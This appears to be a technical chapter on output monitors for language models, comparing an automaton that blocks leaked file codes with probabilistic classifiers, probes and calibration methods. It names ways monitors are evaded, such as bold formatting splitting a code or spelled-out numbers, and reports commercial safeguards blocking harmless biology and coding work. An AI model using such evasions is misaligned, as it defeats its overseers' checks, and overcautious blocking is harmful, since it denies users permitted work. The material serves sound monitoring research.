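Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, and some companies use them to monitor deployed models. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) compared the verdicts of the same probes across runs with different batch sizes and number formats. When the probes read the prompt, 0.076 per cent of verdicts changed. When they read the twentieth generated token, 2.76 per cent changed, but nearly all of these changes came from answers where the two runs had written different text. For those answers,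 12.9 per cent of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15 per cent where the text matched. When the runs used 32-bit numbers and differed only in batch size, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed.

Average accuracy hid most of this, because it moved by only 0.31 percentage points at the twentieth token. Accuracy stays the same when a monitor wrongly clears one text and correctly catches another, then does the reverse on the next run.

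Changes in a model's own refusals also seem to be rare. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) reviewed 63 cases in which batching appeared to change a small model's behaviour and found that 17 were genuine, or about 0.16 per cent of the full set. In a second test on 55 suspicious cases, 22 labels changed with the standard version of vLLM and none changed with routines whose results do not depend on batch size.

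An operator willing to accept slower processing can therefore make a classifier repeatable. The K- monitor is repeatable without special care, because looking up a state in a table involves no rounding. But its verdict is fixed only for a given text, not for a given prompt. If the model answers the same question with K-42 on Monday and without it on Tuesday, the monitor will correctly report a violation on Monday and none on Tuesday.

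### The guarantee as an argument

The guarantee for the K- monitor rests on four premises:

1. The monitor reads every token before anyone receives it, and withholds any token that leads to the prohibited state.
2. The token table is correct.
3. The monitor's code does what the automaton prescribes.
4. The rule forbids every text that its author meant to forbid.

It follows that nobody receives a text that the author meant to forbid.

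None of the premises is about the language model, so the conclusion holds for any model, prompt and temperature, even if an attacker wrote the prompt or rounding errors changed the model's answer. A guarantee based on training would need a premise about how the model behaves on every possible input.

The argument can also be written with sets. Let R be the set of texts the monitor releases, S the set the rule forbids, and M the set the author meant to forbid. The first three premises give R ∩ S = ∅, so no released text breaks the rule. The fourth premise is M ⊆ S. Together they give R ∩ M = ∅.

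S, the text the rule forbids, may include text outside M, the text the company meant to forbid. For example, the rule forbids "K-12 schools", but this false alarm doesn't weaken the guarantee. If the company meant to hide its codes in every spelling, "K-forty-two" does weaken the guarantee, because it is in M but not in S.

#### Does the monitor read every token first?

This depends on how the operator connects the parts of the system. An engineer can list every route from the model to a reader, including logs, error messages and calls to other programs, and check that each one passes through the monitor. It is safer to run the model in a process whose only outgoing connection leads to the monitor, because a forgotten route then fails instead of leaking text.

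The monitor must also check the text as the reader will see it. Many chat programs turn Markdown, a notation for formatting, into formatted text. If the model writes "K-4" and then a "2" between double asterisks, which mark bold type, the automaton returns to q0 at the first asterisk, but the screen shows K-42 with a bold 2. The operator can avoid this by placing the monitor after the formatting step or by extending the rule to cover formatting marks.

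#### Is the token table correct?

The table is correct if T(q, w) = δ*(q, w) for every state q and every token w. A program can check this by running the character automaton again for each entry. For five states and 250,000 tokens of about four characters each, the check takes roughly five million moves, or about a second on a computer. Because the program checks every entry rather than a sample, passing the check proves that the table is correct.

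If the table is right for single tokens, it is right for token streams of any length, because reading a text token by token takes the automaton to the same state as reading it character by character.

The proof holds only if each token always stands for the same characters, which Koo and colleagues also assume. If the list of tokens contains an error, the table will repeat it. An operator can catch such errors by also running the character automaton on the text that readers receive.

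#### Does the code implement the automaton?

The monitor's core is a short loop that reads a token, looks up the next state, and releases or withholds the token. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can verify that the loop always keeps the correct state. The proof still relies on the compiler and hardware working correctly, as any proof about a program does.

Testing can be exhaustive here. If two automata with m and n states ever give different verdicts, they do so on some text of at most m + n − 2 characters. Suppose the code behaves like an automaton with at most five states and treats all characters in each of the table's four groups alike. Then any mistake will show up on some text of at most eight characters. With one character to represent each group, there are only 87,381 such texts, and a program can try them all.

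The assumption about five states fails if the monitor has hidden memory. A server writes many answers at once and needs a separate state for each. If a programming error makes two answers share a state, a harmless "42" in one may trigger a violation because the other has just reached "K-". An unrelated word in one answer may also reset the state and hide a real code in the other. Tests that feed the monitor one text at a time will never find this error.

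#### Does the rule say what its author meant?

No proof can establish this premise, because a proof can only compare one exact rule with another, as the earlier checks on specifications do. If the company wrote a second rule that also covers codes spelled out in words, someone would still have to judge whether that rule matches what the company meant.

A single leaked "K-forty-two" is enough to refute the premise, but no number of examples can prove it, because there are always untested texts. The premise can also become false over time. If the company starts using codes such as KX-07 next year, the monitor will still enforce the old rule correctly.

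Unlike an automaton, a classifier can't be divided into parts that an engineer can check and a part that needs human judgement. Training produces both its decision boundary and its mistakes, so the operator can only estimate how often it is wrong.

### What an auditor can replay

When the monitor stops an answer, it can record the path of states that led to the verdict. For "Use K-42" the path is

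q0 → q0 → q0 → q0 → q0 → q1 → q2 → q3 → q4

The last step shows that the eighth character, "2", caused the violation. The path last left q0 at the fifth character, "K", so the code began there. An auditor can repeat the eight moves by hand from the text and the table, and can confirm that replacing the "2" with a space removes the violation.

To make this possible years later, the operator has to store the text or its tokens, the version of the rule, and the vocabulary if the log contains token numbers. Storing the prompt and the model's settings is not enough, because the model may write something else the next time. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that even a fixed batch shape doesn't guarantee an exact replay, since scheduling, number formats and software versions can still change the arithmetic. The automaton's verdict doesn't depend on any of these. But the log will contain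 the forbidden code, so the company has to protect the log as carefully as the files.

An operator with several rules should give each rule its own prohibited state, even though a smaller automaton could forbid the same text. The nine-state machine that forbids both the codes and the project name "Orion" has a single prohibited state, which doesn't show which rule the text broke. With one prohibited state per rule, the machine has ten states and its path identifies the broken rule.

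The path completely explains the verdict, but it contains no information about why the model wrote the code, or whether the model copied it from a file or made it up. An investigator who wants to know that has to look at the prompt and the documents the model had read.

### Bounding the probability of a violation

An operator can also use a written rule to examine a model before deployment. As in the discussion of masking, Z is the probability that the model writes a permitted text. BEAVER, a program by Suresh and colleagues, calculates lower and upper bounds on Z for a given model, prompt and sampling method. The rule must be a safety property so that the program can discard the beginning of a text as soon as it breaks the rule.

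BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers. At each step it does the following:

1. Choose the most probable unfinished beginning in the tree.
2. Run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. Discard each token that breaks the rule, and add the others to the tree.
4. Update the bounds. The lower bound is the total probability of the finished permitted answers. The upper bound also includes the unfinished beginnings, since all of them might still end well.

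For the K- rule, the third step needs only one row of the token table. In the earlier example, the answer begins "Use K-" and the next token is "42" (67 per cent), "rations" (24 per cent) or "9" (9 per cent). After "Use K-rations", the model has a 75 per cent probability of ending the answer. After "Use K-9", it has a 50 per cent probability of ending the answer and a 20 per cent probability of writing another "9", which completes the code K-99. All other continuations are permitted so far.

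| Beginning examined | Lower bound for Z | Upper bound for Z |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 100% |
| "Use K-" | 0% | 33% |
| "Use K-rations" | 18% | 33% |
| "Use K-9" | 22.5% | 31.2% |

After running the model three times, the program has proved that the probability that an answer with this beginning will contain a code is between 68.8 and 77.5 per cent. The bounds hold whenever the program stops, and more steps can only bring them closer together. To save memory, BEAVER also drops very improbable beginnings. It adds their probability to the upper bound, as if they were all permitted, so the bounds become wider but stay correct.

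Suresh and colleagues tested 12 open models on prompts for four tasks, allowing BEAVER to run the model 100 times per prompt. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that at least 10 per cent of the model's answers would break the rule. On six of the models they also tried a simpler method with ten times the budget, which samples whole answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. The table gives the average share of risky prompts that each method found.

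| Task | Longest answer | BEAVER | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking email addresses | 16 tokens | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 32 tokens | 25.0% | 8.8% |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 48 tokens | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing toxic text | 32 tokens | 10.3% | 4.0% |

The two methods did equally well on email addresses, where answers are short and sampling soon covers most of the possibilities. On longer answers, sampling wasted much of its budget finding the same probable answers again. BEAVER averaged between 9 and 19 seconds per prompt.

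These shares don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because most of the prompts tried to provoke violations. A low share doesn't prove that a model is safe either. BEAVER found no risky prompts for Microsoft's Phi-4 in the toxicity test, but it used almost its whole budget on each prompt, so the bounds usually remained too far apart to determine whether the prompt was risky. Suresh and colleagues explain one Llama model's low figures the same way.

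The proofs are also only as meaningful as the rules. The email task uses a list of known addresses, which an automaton could check the same way as the K- codes. For toxicity, BEAVER proves a bound on how often Detoxify's score will exceed 0.5, which describes the behavior of two neural networks and doesn't directly measure toxic language.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, focuses on violations that are too rare for sampling to find. It adds up the probabilities of all the forbidden beginnings that a search has found. The sum can never exceed the true probability of a violation, because the search may miss some forbidden beginnings but counts only real ones. Subtracting BEAVER's upper bound for Z from 100 per cent also gives the total probability of the violations found so far.

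BEAVER examines the most probable beginnings first, while the newer method also uses the model's internal activations to choose the order. It compares the average activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers and favours beginnings whose activations point towards the harmful ones. If the activations are a poor guide, the search finds fewer violations, but the bound is still correct.

In one experiment, the rule forbade three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling from Phi-4 found no forbidden answer. At temperature 1, the search found several and proved a lower bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ on the probability of a forbidden answer. Though tiny, this bound proves that a forbidden answer is possible even when the program samples only from the ten most probable tokens at each step.

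The method has no exact upper bound and relies on statistics instead. If none of n sampled answers is forbidden, the probability of a violation is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The upper limit on the probability is 0.37 per cent for 1,000 answers but 26 per cent for 12, which is about as many as the budget of 1,000 tokens allowed in the Phi-4 experiment. The true probability for Phi-4 could therefore be almost anything between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 26 per cent.

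When violations are common, sampling gives better lower bounds too. At one setting in an experiment with Llama 3.1 and a list of three hacking tools, 10 per cent of the sampled answers were forbidden. The samples gave a statistical lower bound of 2.7 per cent, while the exact search proved a lower bound of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. An operator should therefore sample first, and search the tree if sampling finds nothing.

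Both methods need the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which many commercial services don't provide. Each bound also applies to only one prompt. To estimate the risk across many prompts, Suresh and colleagues randomly sampled 50 texts designed to make a model leak addresses and placed each one before the same question. For one Llama model, 29 of the 50 combinations were risky, which implies with 95 per cent confidence that between 43 and 72 per cent of all such combinations are risky. Each of the 50 results is a proof, but the estimate for all combinations is statistical.

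Run-to-run variation affects these bounds as well. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes it as a shift in the model's token probabilities, which BEAVER takes as given, so a bound calculated on one server may be slightly wrong on another. The monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on any probability. The bounds are useful to an operator who uses a monitor mainly because they show how often it will have to intervene. If the model would write a code in 70 per cent of its answers to common questions, stopping all those answers would make the assistant useless, and the operator should change the prompt or the model first.

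### Does the model itself follow the rule?

An operator might also ask whether the model has learned the rule, so that it would follow it without a monitor. Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, propose a test that compares a model's probabilities with the states of a DFA. A model (ε, δ)-matches the automaton if it meets two conditions:

- After any two beginnings that lead to the same state, the model behaves almost the same way, with a difference of at most ε.
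- After two beginnings that lead to different states, the model gives clearly different probabilities, by at least δ, to continuations that the automaton treats differently.

The conditions follow Nerode's theorem about equivalent beginnings, and Laufer and Kleinberg call their measure the Myhill–Nerode divergence, after Nerode and the mathematician John Myhill. In the K- example, "Use K-" and "Ask for K-" both lead to q2, so the model should continue them in much the same way. "Use K-" and "Use K-4" lead to different states, and "2" is forbidden immediately after "Use K-4" but not after "Use K-", so the model should give "2" clearly different probabilities after these two texts.

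The test measures whether a model tracks the states, not whether it obeys the rule. A model that answers every question with "Hello" never prints a code, but it fails the second condition because it treats all beginnings alike. A good assistant may fail the first condition for harmless reasons. "The capital of France is" and "Two plus two is" both leave the K- automaton in q0, but the model should continue them differently. The test suits languages in which the automaton captures everything that matters about a text, and Laufer and Kleinberg trained their own models on synthetic languages.

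An earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, shows why such a test is useful. It too derives measures from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, and it applies them to models trained on games, logic puzzles and navigation. The models did well on existing tests, but the new measures revealed errors in what they had learned about the underlying automaton. A model can choose a permitted next step almost every time and still fail to distinguish situations that allow different steps later.

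Because the test uses only the model's output probabilities, it can't show how the model produces them. A model that passes may store something like the automaton's state, or it may work out the answer from the text at every step. To find out, researchers have to examine the activations. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes such an experiment with small models trained on three artificial languages, in which a simple classifier was trained to predict the automaton's current state from the activations. The classifier could fully separate the states for the two languages that the models had learned perfectly, but not for the third, on which the best model predicted 98.3 per cent of tokens correctly.

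Even a perfect separation would show only that the activations contain the state, not that the model uses it to choose the next token. A high score on either test also wouldn't replace the monitor, because the model could still write K-42 after a beginning that researchers haven't tried.

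## How probabilistic output classifiers compare

The K- rule permits "K-forty-two" because nobody listed that spelling. An output classifier might still catch it, because classifiers learn from examples of permitted and forbidden text instead of following a list.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier's verdict depends on where the operator sets the threshold for its score. Suppose the company trains a classifier to recognise its codes in any wording, and the classifier gives four answers these scores:

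| Answer | Reveals a code? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Use K-42" | yes | 0.98 |
| "Use K-forty-two" | yes | 0.85 |
| "K-12 schools" | no | 0.40 |
| "Open file K, number six times seven" | yes | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier stops the first two answers and lets "K-12 schools" through, so it does better than the automaton on two of the four. But it misses the riddle in the last row. A threshold of 0.25 catches the riddle but also stops "K-12 schools". No threshold gets all four right, because a harmless answer scores higher than a forbidden one. Moving the threshold only trades missed violations for false alarms, though better training may change the scores.

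At a given threshold, a classifier has a detection rate, the share of violations that raise an alarm, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless texts that do. Many studies instead report how often a violation scores higher than a harmless text, which can hide poor detection at low false-alarm rates. For example, if 1 per cent of harmless texts score higher than every violation and the rest score lower, the classifier ranks 99 per cent of pairs correctly but detects no violations at any false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a similar result for monitors of AI agents, where strong ranking did not always produce usable first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

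### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one output in 10,000 is a violation, and a classifier has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. For a million outputs, the expected numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Permitted outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94 per cent. In general, if π is the share of violations, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

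πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99 per cent, because the false alarms come from the far larger group of permitted outputs. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could stop no more than about one in 10,500 permitted outputs.

How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. If it triggers a second check, the operator has to run about 10,000 extra checks per million outputs, which may add little work. If it ends the answer, the classifier cuts off about 105 harmless answers for each violation it stops.

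The automaton can also raise many false alarms. If the company sells schoolbooks and one answer in a hundred mentions "K-12", the K- monitor also raises about 10,000 false alarms per million outputs. But these all have one known cause, and if no file has the code K-12, an engineer can stop them by giving "K-1" its own state so that the monitor ignores "K-12". A classifier's false alarms rarely have a single cause that an engineer can remove without retraining.

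### Judging text before it is finished

Many classifiers evaluate only finished answers, which is too late for someone reading the text as it is generated. Running such a classifier after every token gives earlier results, but the classifier was trained on complete texts and has to classify fragments.

Li, Sheng and colleagues measured how much this matters in *From Judgment to Interference* and built the Streaming Content Monitor, a classifier for unfinished text. They trained it on FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompt-answer pairs with a label for every token. To produce the labels, a language model marked the harmful sentences, and a program then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in them as harmful.

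During training, the monitor has two outputs. One scores each token, and the other classifies the whole answer from its last token. A penalty applies when the two are inconsistent, for example when the answer is classified as harmful but no token is. This trains the token scorer to use early signs that an answer will become harmful. Li and colleagues discard the whole-answer classifier after training.

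The monitor stops an answer once it has counted k harmful tokens. Raising k increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84 to 98 per cent, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99 to 91 per cent. The operator has to choose both k and the threshold for counting a token as harmful.

The table compares classifiers built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each class, harmful and harmless, and averages the two results.

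| Classifier | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers stopped | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, finished answers | 98.3% | 1.9% | 98.2% |
| 1.5B, same method after every token | 98.7% | 20.8% | 87.8% |
| 1.5B, Streaming Content Monitor | 98.0% | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| 7B, finished answers | 92.3% | 6.7% | 92.8% |
| 7B, same method after every token | 98.4% | 36.8% | 78.6% |
| 7B, Streaming Content Monitor | 97.2% | 2.3% | 97.5% |

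Running the ordinary classifiers after every token caught slightly more harmful answers but stopped between a fifth and more than a third of the harmless ones. The Streaming Content Monitor avoided most of these false alarms, and its macro F1 stayed above 95 per cent at all three sizes tested. It stopped harmful answers after 18 per cent of their tokens on average and caught about half of them within the first tenth. It still has to process the whole of a harmless answer before clearing it.

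About 44 per cent of the answers in FineHarm are harmful, a far larger share than in ordinary use. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful and the 1.5B monitor kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct. The scores also measure agreement with labels that other models produced, so they don't show how often a person would agree with the monitor.

### Repeated checks

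A classifier that checks a growing text has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the probability is 0.1 per cent at each check and the classifier checks an answer 500 times. If the checks were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A classifier's successive checks of a growing answer are not independent, because a text of 201 tokens is almost the same as its first 200 tokens. With 500 checks per answer and a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per check, the share of answers that trigger a false alarm could be anywhere from 0.1 per cent, if all checks of an answer always agreed, to 50 per cent, if no answer ever triggered more than one false alarm. The operator can't work out from the rate per check alone where in this range the rate per answer lies.

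*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) avoids modelling how the checks depend on one another. An answer raises an alarm if and only if its highest score exceeds the threshold. The operator can therefore collect harmless answers, run the classifier on each from beginning to end, and record only the highest score. Setting a threshold that few of these scores exceed controls the false-alarm rate for whole answers, however many checks each one involves.

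The collected answers are only a sample, so the operator needs a margin for chance. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use conformal risk control, a general method for setting such margins. If a threshold would stop k of n harmless calibration answers, and the operator wants a false-alarm rate of at most ε, the threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

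The formula counts the next answer as one more false alarm. With 1,000 calibration answers and a limit of 1 per cent, k can be at most 9, so the operator picks the lowest threshold that stops no more than nine of them. (Schirmer and colleagues score safety instead of danger, so their monitor raises an alarm when a score falls below the threshold.) With fewer than 99 answers, no threshold meets the 1 per cent limit. The operator needs about 10,500 harmless answers to reach the false alarm rate at which half of the alarms in the earlier example would be real.

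This guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too low. A stricter method keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen confidence. Sadhuka and colleagues' version needs at least 299 harmless answers for a limit of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence.

Both guarantees assume that future answers resemble the calibration answers. A new version of the model, a new group of users or an attacker can break this assumption. The guarantees also limit only false alarms, so a classifier that never raises an alarm satisfies both.

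Schirmer and colleagues can instead calibrate the threshold to limit missed violations, but this leaves the number of false alarms uncontrolled. For a limit of 1 per cent, the operator needs at least 99 known violations. If one output in 10,000 is a violation, finding 99 means reviewing about a million ordinary outputs. Provoking violations is faster, but they may differ from those that occur in normal use.

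Repeated checking would interrupt far fewer harmless answers if the scores were true probabilities. If a monitor computed the exact probability that the finished answer would be safe, given the text so far, and interrupted whenever this fell below 50 per cent, more than half of the interrupted answers would otherwise have ended as violations. Since only one answer in 10,000 is a violation, the monitor would interrupt at most about one harmless answer in 10,000, even if it checked after every token.

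Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, prove a general bound of this kind. If every prompt leads to a safe answer with probability p, and the monitor steps in when the probability of safety falls below c, the share of safe answers it disturbs is at most

(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − p) / p)

Their system masks every token that would take this probability below c. In practice, a trained classifier has to estimate the probability, and its errors can break the bound, so Einbinder and colleagues choose c using conformal risk control.

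### One threshold or the whole history

Schirmer and colleagues tested whether a monitor needs anything more than a single calibrated threshold. They compared their method, the CRC Monitor (short for conformal risk control), with e-valuator, which uses the full history of scores. At each step, e-valuator estimates the ratio

Mₜ = p(scores so far | bad answer) / p(scores so far | good answer)

and raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a calibrated threshold. Several mildly worrying scores can therefore add up to an alarm, whereas the CRC Monitor needs one score that is bad enough on its own.

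The tests used the same scores for both monitors. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a separate model judged each step of a solution. On FineHarm, the scores came from the Streaming Content Monitor. On Anthropic's Red Teaming data, which records people trying to provoke harmful replies, Meta's classifier Llama Guard scored the conversation after each turn. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* gives these approximate results for a false-alarm limit of 20 per cent:

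| Test | Detected: CRC Monitor | Detected: e-valuator | Alarm after: CRC Monitor | Alarm after: e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, answers by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, answers by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The last two columns show how much of the answer or conversation had passed, on average, before the alarm. On three of the tests, the simple method did about as well as the complicated one. On the Red Teaming conversations, the simple method detected fewer of the harmful conversations than the complicated one (32 per cent against 54 per cent), but it raised its alarms earlier, after 26 per cent of the conversation rather than 55 per cent.

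The CRC Monitor may not be faster on the same conversation, because each average covers only the conversations that the monitor caught. The CRC Monitor may have caught mainly those that were obviously harmful from the start, while E-valuator's later average may include difficult cases that the CRC Monitor missed. A limit of 20 per cent is also far too high for most products, since it allows the monitor to interrupt one harmless conversation in five.

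Sadhuka and colleagues reached a different conclusion. In their own tests on six datasets, e-valuator detected more failures than a calibrated threshold on the raw score and stopped them earlier. Each group found its own method better, and the tasks differed, so neither result establishes which is better in general.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the way the monitors combined them. Both monitors caught nearly everything on FineHarm, where the classifier had been trained on the same kind of data, but much less on the Red Teaming conversations, where Llama Guard supplied the scores. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a score that needs almost no extra computation, the probability Mistral-7B assigned to its least likely token in each step. With this score, detection on MATH fell from over 90 per cent to about 50 per cent at a false-alarm limit of about 30 per cent.

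### Certifying a classifier's score

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines a classifier with backtracking. The language model writes one claim at a time, usually ending at a full stop or a new line. A classifier for unsafe content, called a guardrail model, then scores the text. If the text scores as too unsafe, the program deletes the latest claim and lets the language model try again. If the retries keep failing, the program makes random changes to the language model's stored internal state so that it writes something different.

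Kang and colleagues also calculate an upper bound on the average risk of the answers. The bound depends on the average risk score in a calibration set and on its size. Even if the guardrail gave each of 1,000 calibration answers a risk score of zero, the bound at 95 per cent confidence would be about 0.3 per cent, because a sample of that size isn't enough to rule out a small risk.

In tests with prompts designed to defeat the model's safety training, every setting the method certified for a risk below 10 per cent stayed below that level. The program took about 7 seconds per answer, or less than 5 when it reused the guardrail's earlier calculations. Generating ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and gave a higher average risk.

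The certified risk is the guardrail's own score. The program rewrites claims until the guardrail accepts them, and the same score then measures success. If the guardrail consistently misses a certain kind of harm, the certified risk stays low while the model keeps producing it. BEAVER's bounds on Detoxify scores have the same limitation.

Kang and colleagues also state a theorem that their procedure, without the random changes, gives exactly the model's distribution restricted to accepted texts. This can't hold in general if the program goes back only to the start of the rejected claim, because it would keep each opening as often as the model first chose it, as safegen does, however rarely that opening leads to an accepted text.

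### Classifiers in commercial use

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures for classifiers that run on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system. A probe that needs little compute checks every exchange. If it flags one as suspicious, a separate classifier examines that exchange and the system combines the two scores. According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe passes on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, and its score has a weight of 55 per cent in the combined score.

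In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier version. It needed less than a fortieth of the computing of a classifier that examines every exchange in full. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1 per cent to the computing needed to run the model.

United Nations University calls the 0.05 per cent a false-positive rate, but it is the share of all exchanges flagged, including any real violations. In the example with one violation in 10,000 outputs and 95 per cent detection, a system that flagged 0.05 per cent of outputs would raise 500 alarms per million. Of these, 95 would be real, or 19 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent before.

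These figures date from January 2026, and Anthropic chose much broader classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the harmful ones. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

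Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Anthropic reports fewer false positives for the later Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.

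With Fable 5.2, the classifiers still check every request and can block an answer after it has begun. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells users to expect frequent diversions in cybersecurity and advises against using the models for professional biology research. It gives no overall false-alarm rate.

A low average false-alarm rate can also hide heavy blocking in one field. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent when its safeguards were active. If science questions are a small part of traffic, an operator can meet a low overall limit on false alarms and still make the assistant nearly useless to scientists. To prevent this, the operator has to calibrate and report the false-alarm rate separately for each field.

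According to NeuralTrust, a security company that summarised OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI also runs classifiers during generation on some GPT-5.6 models. These classifiers read the model's internal activations and can pause the stream. A separate check then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The pause has the same purpose as the three-character buffer for the K- rule, but the software can't determine in advance how much of the text already sent was part of the problem.

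### The two kinds of monitor side by side

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK* that tests of guardrails concentrate on blocked attacks and often neglect delay, memory use and harmless requests blocked by mistake. The choice between an automaton and a classifier also depends on how the written rule differs from the intended rule.

| | Automaton | Output classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of meaning | only the forms in the rule | many wordings that nobody listed |
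| Error against the written rule | none, if the table and code are correct | unavoidable, but measurable on labelled examples |
| Error against the intended rule | every unlisted wording and every harmless match | misses and false alarms, usually spread over many wordings |
| Cost | one table lookup per token | from about 1 per cent extra computing to a second model |
| Explanation | the path of states | a score, sometimes with the tokens that raised it |
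| Upkeep | edit the rule and rebuild the table | collect examples, retrain and recalibrate |

Classifiers are strongest when the intended rule is about meaning, as it is for most policies. Nobody can list every way to explain how to build a weapon, threaten someone or reveal a secret, especially across many languages. A classifier can recognise a paraphrase by its similarity to examples with the same meaning, even if they share few words. The Streaming Content Monitor caught about 97 per cent of the harmful answers in a test set it had not trained on, without anyone having written patterns for them.

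Even for the company's codes, a classifier may catch more leaks than the automaton. Suppose 20 per cent of leaks use an unlisted spelling. The automaton misses all of these, while a classifier that detects 95 per cent of leaks misses only 5 per cent. If users learn the rule and start asking for codes in words, the automaton may miss nearly every leak. Attackers can adapt to a classifier too, as the Amazon researchers showed, but they usually have to search for a wording that works instead of working it out from the rule.

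An operator can estimate either monitor's error against the intended rule by having people label a sample of outputs. If the sample contains a missed "K-forty-two", an engineer can add number words to the automaton's pattern and prove that it now catches that spelling everywhere. Adding the same example to a classifier's training data may also help it catch similar wordings, such as "K-quarante-deux", but it can change verdicts on unrelated texts, so the operator has to test the whole classifier again.

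Anthropic spent several weeks updating its biology classifier. It rewrote the instructions that define permitted and blocked content, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. An automaton takes less work to change but may need changing more often, because every new spelling requires a change.

How much computation a classifier needs depends on its design. In Li and colleagues' tests, the Streaming Content Monitor took about as long to judge a token as a model of the same size took to generate one. The two can work in parallel, so the user hardly notices a delay, but the operator has to run a second model. Probes need far less computation because they reuse calculations the main model has already done. The K- monitor needs neither a second model nor a graphics processor.

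A classifier's explanation is also weaker than an automaton's. The Streaming Content Monitor can show which tokens it counted as harmful, and most of the words at which it stopped were verbs and nouns. This helps a reviewer find the relevant passage, but the reviewer can't confirm the verdict from a written rule, as they can with an automaton's path of states. Rounding may also change a verdict if the score is close to the threshold.

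### Running both

An operator can combine the monitors by stopping an answer when either raises an alarm, or only when both do. Suppose the automaton catches 80 per cent of leaks and stops 0.2 per cent of harmless answers, while the classifier catches 95 per cent of leaks and stops 1 per cent of harmless answers. The results depend on how far their errors overlap:

| | Leaks caught | If errors are independent | Harmless answers stopped | If errors are independent |
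|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if either alarms | 95–100% | 99% | 1–1.2% | 1.198% |
| Stop only if both alarm | 75–80% | 76% | 0–0.2% | 0.002% |

The automaton's and the classifier's errors are rarely independent, since a strange spelling that the automaton misses may also be difficult for the classifier. If the classifier's misses were all unlisted spellings, the automaton would add no detections on average. But it would still guarantee that no code in the listed form gets through, even if an attacker found a prompt whose output the classifier always misses.

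This guarantee holds only if the automaton can block an answer by itself. If either alarm is enough to block an answer, every released text has passed the automaton, so the classifier can only add protection. If both alarms are required, a single classifier mistake can let K-42 through.

If K-12 is the code of a real file but also appears in phrases like "K-12 schools", the operator can compromise by letting the classifier decide about "K-12" and the automaton alone decide about the other 99 codes. This removes most of the false alarms and keeps the absolute guarantee for those 99 codes. For K-12, the company has only the classifier's detection rate.

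The operator should calibrate the automaton and the classifier together. If each stops up to 1 per cent of harmless answers, together they may stop up to 2 per cent. To stay within 1 per cent overall, the operator can run both on the same harmless calibration answers and count those that either monitor stops. If the automaton alone exceeds the limit, changing the classifier's threshold can't help, and someone has to rewrite the automaton's rule.

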